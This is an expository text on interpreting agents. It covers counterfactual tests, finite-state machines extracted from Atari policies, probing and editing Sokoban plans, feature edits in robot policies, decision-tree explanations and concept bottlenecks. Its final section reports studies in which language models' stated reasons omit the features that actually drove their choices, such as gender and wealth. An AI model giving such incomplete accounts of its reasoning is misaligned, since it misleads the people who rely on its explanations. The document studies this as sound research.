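In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), researchers trained a sequence model on the behaviour of agents pursuing a series of subgoals, without labelling the subgoals. They then used linear probes to read the current subgoal from the model's activity. Accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and rose to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. The model had learned something about the subgoals from behaviour alone, but the probes at that depth were still wrong about half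 the time.

### Changing one feature

Suppose the junction car's record includes the loudness of the rival's engine. All engines on the recorded road are alike, and loudness is 100/y in some unit. One model gives way when x is greater than y, and another when x is greater than 100 divided by the loudness. The two models make the same prediction for every record and drive identically on this road, so neither held-out data nor control can separate them.

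The observer now keeps the car 15 metres from the junction and changes one thing at a time.

| State | Rival's distance | Loudness | Distance model | Loudness model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 10 m | 10 | Gives way | Gives way |
| Quieter engine | 10 m | 5 | Gives way | Drives on |
| Rival farther away, engine sound amplified | 20 m | 10 | Drives on | Gives way |

If the car gives way to the quiet rival, the loudness model is wrong. But the distance model could be wrong too, because the car might give way whenever either cue suggests that a rival is near. The third state tests this, because a car that responds to either cue would give way there, while a car that uses only distance would drive on.

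*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for features inside a language model. Adding a feature tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. If an agent has a backup cue, a feature can be sufficient without being necessary.

The observer should write down each model's prediction before the test, since almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. Interventions can't distinguish x − y from its cube, and they provide no evidence about variables that stayed fixed. An artificial state may also be so unfamiliar that the agent reacts to the unfamiliarity itself.

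### Extracting a finite-state machine

If the agent's internals are open, the observer can check what it stores. Koul and colleagues suspected that the continuous numbers in a recurrent policy's memory often encode only a few distinct memories. Their method converts the network into a Moore machine, which has a finite set of states, one action for each state, and a table that gives the next state for each observation. It has five steps:

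1. Run the trained network and record its memory and its processed observations at every step.
2. Train two autoencoders, one to reproduce the memory and one to reproduce the observations. Every unit in an autoencoder's narrow middle layer, the quantised bottleneck, can only be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the network, so that memory and observations must pass through them. If the score drops, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
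4. Run the combined network again, list all the codes that occur, and record which memory code follows each pair of memory code and observation code.
5. Minimise the machine by merging states that produce the same actions whatever observations follow, and merging observations that have the same effects.

A bottleneck with 64 units allows 3⁶⁴ codes, or about 3 × 10³⁰, but far fewer occur in practice. The table shows the Atari results with a 64-unit bottleneck for memory and a 100-unit bottleneck for observations.

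| Game | States before and after minimisation | Observations before and after | Network's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 380 → 4 | 374 → 12 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 49 → 33 | 1 → 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,173 → 13 | 1,167 → 79 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 1,898 → 8 | 1,874 → 30 | 773 | 423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,495 → 8 | 1,502 → 29 | 1,820 | 1,335 |

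The Freeway policy always moves up. The Bowling policy plays a fixed sequence of actions and ignores the screen, which is not obvious from watching it play. With a larger bottleneck for observations, the Pong machine had three states, one for each action, and the next state depended only on the current observation. Koul and colleagues concluded that the Pong policy needs no memory.

The method was also tested on tasks with known minimal machines. In an artificial task with a hidden mode, 11 of 12 runs recovered the correct machine. The other run was 98% accurate but produced a machine with 50 states instead of 10. In another test, networks had to recognise strings from seven simple languages of zeros and ones. One run was 96% accurate but produced a machine with 115 states instead of 4. A small loss of accuracy can therefore come with many extra states.

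The known answer in these tests was the smallest machine that performs the task. The researchers did not specify the networks' internal workings, so the tests show that the method recovers the right behaviour in its simplest form, but they do not show that the networks work that way inside.

### Why the smallest machine can mislead

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, object that minimisation merges states with different meanings. Suppose a car stops for other cars and for red lights, and in both cases moves off when its sensor reports a clear road. The two kinds of waiting have the same action and the same possible futures, so minimisation merges them. But the car's network may store them separately, and an auditor would want to know what the car is waiting for. The researchers found that quite different moments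 of play led to the same state in the minimal Pong machine.

They start instead from the full machine and simplify only the drawing, for example by replacing a sequence without branches with a single arrow. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. The simplified drawing of one Pong machine with 384 states had a single decision point. The machine reached it once per round and then entered one of three loops.

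The screens that led to different loops were almost identical. The ball starts in a slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the policy had learned a separate routine for each. To test whether this mattered, Danesh and colleagues removed branches one at a time, forced the machine to take the most common remaining branch, and restored a branch only if the score fell too far. In Pong, they could remove every branch but one without losing a point. In all seven Atari games they studied, the result was a fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on the screen.

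One Pong policy thus seemed to need no memory and another no observations, and both simplified machines kept the maximum score of 21. This is probably because the games were deterministic. If a game always unfolds the same way, the screen and the time determine each other, so a policy can choose its action from either. The full Pong machines also had nearly as many observations as states, which suggests that most observations occurred in only one state. Minimisation could then merge states freely, because their recorded transitions did not conflict.

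The number of states in the minimal machine also depended on the size of the bottleneck. For Space Invaders, the machine had 30 states with one pair of bottlenecks and 11 with another, although both versions scored 1,820. Either number therefore reflects the method as much as the size of the agent's memory. The same is true of the full machines, which had 2,479 and 1,659 states for Breakout.

In a simulated Moon landing with random variation, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points with the smaller bottlenecks, so observations did matter there. But the resulting machine still had 1,387 states, far too many for a person to follow.

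### Reading and editing a plan

An observer can look for one feature in the network and then change it, instead of compressing the whole network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had learned by trial and error, without being given a planning procedure or a model of the game.

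The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The labels came from the agent's later moves. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square.

A probe might compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. To check for this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reads out all the steps of a plan at once so that the probe can't work out later steps from its earlier answers. For animals, past behaviour provides a baseline. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares artificial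 agents with recordings from fruit flies, and hypothesises that internal activity will predict future turns better than past behaviour does.

To test whether the agent uses the features, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the stored numbers for squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one:

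g′ = g + w,

where g is the list of 32 numbers for a square and w is the probe's vector. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with edits based on random vectors of similar length.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
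| Box's path, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, so a success rate of 30% would not have been evidence. The edits also changed the plan that the probes decoded from the network, as expected if the agent had adopted a new plan. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 200 independent levels would have provided.

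In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read a similar network's plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each with one number per square. The researchers classified 59 of them as storing planned paths, such as "a box on this square will move right". Erasing the memory of these 59 channels at each step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of path channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3%.

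Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the features to make the agent take a different next action. Edits to the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probe vectors. For the agent's own movement, channel edits worked 53.2% of the time and probe vectors 20.7%, much lower than in the study by Bush and colleagues. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and their test included moments when it was. An edit's success rate therefore depends on the situations tested as well as the feature.

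They also identified connections that extend a planned path from one square to the next. Strengthening these by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it was trained on 10 × 10 boards. This is a stronger result than redirecting a single move because it follows from an account of how the network builds its plans. They found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other trained networks, but couldn't interpret 21 of the original network's channels.

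In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, but withheld the results of Bush and colleagues. Over three runs, the AI agents rediscovered an average of 8.3 of 11 findings. They were better at finding features with probes than at showing that the network acts on those features.

### When an edit works backwards

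Robot policies are larger, and their features rarely line up with single channels. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They named a direction after a concept, such as "the gripper closes next", and accepted the name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time the direction was active in new episodes. Two sets learned from different random starts shared 81% to 83% of their named directions.

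An autoencoder never reproduces the activity perfectly, so replacing the activity with its output would disturb the policy even without an edit. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) avoids this by adding only the intended change,

h′ = h + (α − 1) Σ zᵢdᵢ,

where h is the original activity, zᵢ is the strength of a chosen feature and dᵢ its direction. Setting α to 0 removes the chosen features, 1 leaves them alone, and 2 doubles them. The edit may still have side effects, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that it can activate other, correlated features.

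Ahmed and colleagues held one named feature at a high value while a simulated robot worked. With the OpenVLA policy, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion features. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%.

With another policy, π0.5, the arm moved the wrong way. Raising the feature for movement in the positive x direction reduced the share of steps with that movement from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. The researchers argue that the feature's name is still correct, because every direction that predicts this decision in π0.5, including those found by ordinary probes, has the opposite effect on the action. The feature clearly influences movement along that axis. But an observer who predicted the result from the feature's name would have been wrong, and no amount of held-out data would have revealed the mistake, because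 the feature predicted the robot's movements correctly until somebody changed it.

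## Explaining decisions with a recovered representation

An observer who has recovered a representation φ and a readout g can use them to determine why the agent took a particular action, why it didn't take another, the smallest change that would have altered its choice, and what it ignores.

### Four questions about one decision

Suppose the junction car also disregards distant rivals, and an observer has fitted this tree to its records:

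- If the rival is more than 50 metres from the junction, the car drives on.
- If the rival is within 50 metres and nearer to the junction than the car (x − y > 0), the car gives way.
- If the rival is within 50 metres but no nearer than the car, the car drives on.

In one recorded state, the car is 30 metres from the junction and the rival is 20 metres from the junction, both travelling at 5 metres per second. The car gives way.

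| Question | How to find the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the car give way? | Follow the branches that lead to the action | The rival was within 50 metres, and nearer than the car |
| Why didn't it drive on? | Take each leaf where the car drives on, and list the conditions that this state fails | The rival was not beyond 50 metres, and the car was not at least as near as the rival |
| What smallest change would have altered the action? | Find the nearest state in one of those leaves | The rival being 10 metres farther back |
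| What does the car ignore? | List the recorded variables that no branch uses | Both speeds and the colour |

The reason an observer gives for a decision depends on how they write the tree. If the car is 10 metres away and the rival 60, the tree above gives the rival's distance as the reason for driving on. An equivalent tree could compare the two distances first, and the reason would then be that the car is nearer than the rival. Both trees give the same action in every state, and either condition is enough for driving on, so an observer who reports one path should check for other sufficient reasons.

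Which change is smallest depends on how the observer measures change. Moving the car forward 10 metres works, and so does moving the rival back 10 metres or moving each 5 metres in those directions. The last option is a straight-line change of only 7.1 metres in the space of distances. Whatever the measure, the observer has to change the state and recompute the features from it. Setting x − y to zero while leaving x at 30 and y at 20 describes a state that can't exist.

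A variable can also be irrelevant in only some states. When the rival is 60 metres away, the car's own distance does not affect its action. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies "even if" explanations, which describe changes that leave the action the same. In the recorded state, the car would have given way even if the rival had been 9 metres farther back.

*Why?* (2021) describes an interface that answers "Why?", "Why not?" and "When?" questions about a policy. A "When?" question asks for the full set of conditions under which the agent takes an action, and there is only one such set. For an agent that acts on beliefs, such as the doctors modelled with INTERPOLE, the smallest change in belief that would alter the choice is the one that crosses the nearest decision boundary.

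### When the explanation is true only of the model

All these answers come from the fitted tree. They are true of the tree by construction, but they may be false of the car.

On the road where everybody drives at 5 metres per second, a tree that uses arrival times, with a limit of 10 seconds in place of 50 metres, fits the records exactly as well as the distance tree. Both trees predict that the car would have driven on if the rival had been 10 metres farther back. Changing the rival's speed would have made no difference under the distance tree, but under the arrival-time tree the car would have driven on if the rival had been travelling at 3.3 metres per second, because both vehicles would then have needed 6 seconds to reach the junction.

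The observer can answer this objection by claiming only what the records support. The observer could say that, with both vehicles travelling at 5 metres per second, the car gave way to a nearer rival and would probably have driven on if the rival had been 10 metres farther back. Comparing distances and comparing arrival times fit the records equally well, so the observer would say this too and make no claim about whether the car ignores speed.

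*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* similarly treats the fitted model as a scientific instrument for examining the agent, and asks researchers to make its uncertainties explicit. It also points out that a model's agreement with the agent depends on whether the observer measures it in the states the agent visits, those the model would visit if it were in control, or those that matter for a particular question. An answer about the smallest change requires agreement near the changed state, which high average accuracy doesn't guarantee.

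This reply works only against rival representations the observer has thought of. If nobody had considered arrival times, the explanation would still contain the false claim that the car ignores speed, and it would look just as careful.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) concede that explanations of this kind may not match the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, as when people explain what a pet is doing. That standard seems right for someone sharing a corridor with a robot, but it is weak for an auditor, who wants to know what the agent will do in states nobody has recorded.

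### Accuracy and size

A small tree is easier to read but may give wrong answers near its boundaries. The ten-step staircase that replaces x − y when that feature is missing is right about most states. But if the distances range from 0 to 60 metres, for example, its explanation for the recorded state would be that the car was between 30 and 36 metres away and the rival was less than 33 metres away. This would not show that the car compares distances, and the smallest change in the rival's position needed to alter the decision would be 13 metres instead of 10. More steps would reduce the error but make the tree longer.

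Size affects the four questions differently. A balanced tree with 450 leaves needs at most nine comparisons for any one decision, so the answer to "why" stays fairly short. But an observer has to check the whole tree to find out what the agent ignores everywhere.

A tree that predicts only actions also can't show whether an action was a good one. To test how adding this information affects action prediction, Bewley and Lawry used a simulated vehicle on a straight road. They compared trees fitted only to actions with trees fitted with equal weight to actions, expected future reward and changes in the state. The combined trees were furthest behind at around 50 to 100 leaves, but predicted actions almost as well by 200 leaves. They therefore needed to be larger to predict actions about as well while also predicting reward and state changes.

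### Whether explanations help people predict an agent

Researchers often test an explanation by asking people to predict the agent's next action. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that explanations tested this way can't mention the next action, and suggests also asking people to predict the agent's goals and sub-goals.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a decision tree to an agent's behaviour, extracted the path for a given state, and had a language model put that path into words. Their agents searched a building for victims, removing rubble on the way. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, and others explored every room first. The researchers had written these policies, so they knew the right explanations.

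The path mattered most in states where both kinds of agent would take the same action. For agents that explored first, GPT-4 identified the strategy correctly in 18 of 20 such cases when it was given the path. When it was given examples of the agent's states and actions instead, it was never correct, because it treated clearing rubble as the agent's goal.

In the human study, 29 university students predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were 4.0 times as high with the path-based explanations as with no explanation. If people would otherwise be right half the time, this would raise their accuracy to 80%. The odds were also 14.2 times as high as with explanations based on examples of states and actions, and 18.1 times as high as with a mechanical description of the same path. These ratios suggest that the other two kinds of explanation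 were worse than none. The result for the mechanical description suggests that a correct path helps little if people find it hard to follow.

The participants did not significantly prefer the path-based explanations to the example-based ones, even though the example-based ones led to much worse predictions. Some said that an explanation that didn't fit this agent could still be right for another one. The participants also did not reliably detect false statements, so satisfaction ratings are weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

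Other studies test only whether people can read a model. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people saw states from the game MsPacman together with a decision tree, and had to work out the tree's action. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave 15 people a similar task with a tree, a list of rules and a small network. Such tests don't show whether people understand the agent the model came from. In *ReShap*, the tree scored higher than the trained policy, so the two can't have behaved identically.

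Prediction scores also need a baseline. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) analyses one task with four possible answers, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, and another with 144, where it would be right 0.7% of the time. In the study of "even if" explanations, people who had trained on examples from an existing method correctly predicted 68.62% of actions. The study compared three methods with one another, so this figure alone doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

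### Agents that act on named concepts

An engineer can avoid much of the gap between model and agent by building an agent whose representation people can read. In a concept bottleneck, one part of the agent turns the state into named concepts, such as "the door is open", and the policy chooses an action using only these concepts. The concepts are φ(s), so nobody has to infer the representation from behaviour.

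Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built such agents for Atari games. The agents start from a list of objects with properties such as position and size, and fixed functions compute relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to play from these, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree. The tree approximates the network, but it then replaces the network in playing the game, so its explanations apply to the agent itself.

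In Pong, the tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, and their heights have a correlation of 99.6%. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agent's performance dropped to the level of random play.

Ordinary deep networks failed in the same way. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to them had looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles. Inspecting the readable agent thus revealed a weakness that it shared with opaque ones, although confirming this required a test with the opponent invisible. Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which could play with the opponent visible or invisible. It scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the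 earlier agent and 16.4 for a deep network.

They report that their agents did at least as well as deep networks on all nine games they tried. In Skiing, though, the whole advantage came from the researchers' guidance, which included extra rewards. The agents also got their information about objects from the game's memory, which is nearly free of errors. Their concepts could not describe a maze like MsPacman's.

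For other tasks, somebody usually has to label the concepts. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) compared their method, LICORICE, with an earlier one that used 1 to 15 million labelled states per task. LICORICE alternates between learning the concepts and learning the policy, so that the labels cover the situations a better policy reaches. It skips many near-identical successive states and requests labels where several concept predictors disagree. With 300 to 500 labels in three simple tasks, 3,000 in Boxing and 5,000 in Pong, it achieved nearly the maximum reward in all five.

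Ye and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as the labeller. With its labels, the agents reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two grid worlds, but less than 25% in the other three tasks. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so these failures may be weak evidence of how well automatic labelling would work today.

The choice of concepts can also reduce performance. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) chooses concepts automatically from a long list. For each pair of states, the algorithm finds the largest difference between them in the value of any action, then looks for a small set of concepts that distinguishes the two states in pairs where this difference is large. At the junction, "the rival is nearer" would separate safe states from dangerous ones, while "the car is red" would not.

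On a pole-balancing task scored from 0 to 100, the agent scored only 38 with two concepts and 43 with concept predictors that were 85% accurate, but 77 with three concepts and 95% accuracy. In Pong and a simulation of insulin dosing, even 95% accuracy was not enough for near-optimal performance. The amount of performance lost by making the representation readable therefore varies a lot between tasks.

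Some agents learn their concepts without labels. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) names such concepts afterwards, according to the input each one depends on most. Switching individual concepts on or off had very different effects on the agents' play, so the concepts influence the policy. But the names are an observer's interpretation, and they can be wrong in the same way as the names of features found in an ordinary network.

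*Prism* (2026) reports no measurable loss of performance from adding a bottleneck to an agent that plays Go. The agent won every game against the program GnuGo. The researchers then replaced its moves with random ones whenever a particular concept was active. The win rate fell to 51.8% when they did this for a concept active in 15.4% of states, but it fell by only 9.4 percentage points for the most common concept, active in 33% of states. How often an agent uses a concept is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The experiment shows that the agent needs good moves in those states, but it is weaker evidence about what the concept means.

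### Comparing a language model's reasons with its choices

A language model can make choices and give reasons for them. An observer can infer from the choices which features matter, and check whether the stated reasons include those features.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 compares two applicants for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age and skills but never gender.

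To measure how faithful a model's explanations are, Matton and colleagues had another language model list the concepts in each question and write new versions with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept is the average KL divergence between the model's answers to the edited and original questions. They also recorded how often the model's explanations implied that the concept had mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between this frequency and the effect across concepts, so it is high when explanations mainly mention the concepts with the largest effects.

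In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. One man asks for help with measuring, the other checks the oven, and the model is asked who is generally incompetent. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
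| How wealthy each man was | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered that the question could not be decided, and explained that this was because the men's actions were ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man asking for help, although his actions were as ambiguous as before. They suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid judgements involving social identity, an influence its explanations didn't mention.

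On 30 questions about social bias, the faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The uncertainty ranges are wide (0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o on the social questions), so the ranking of the models is unreliable. A single score can also hide which omissions matter. GPT-3.5 had the highest scores, but its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's did.

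These explanations show what models mention when they justify an answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report the weights of particular features when asked directly. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice, such as between two flats. The options differ in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height, and each character has a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character chooses the option with the higher weighted sum.

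The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had each model make 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to infer the weights from those choices. The inferred weights are a recovered representation with known features and a simple readout. The researchers also asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, using separate conversations so that the models could not look back at their choices. The table gives the correlation between reported and inferred weights.

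| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own preferences for new characters | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Own preferences, after practice in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had not been trained on the choices, reported weights that barely correlated with the trained ones (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense can't explain the results. A correlation of 0.54 still means the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the inferred ones. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the inference, since 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights.

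To give the models practice in reporting their weights, the researchers showed them the correct weights for some characters and tested them on others. The models also got better at reporting preferences that nobody had trained into them, which makes the improvement more useful to an observer. But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Learning to choose in a certain way may also have taught the models to describe themselves accordingly, without any access to the process behind the choice. An observer should therefore test a stated reason like any other proposed feature, by changing it and checking whether the choice changes.
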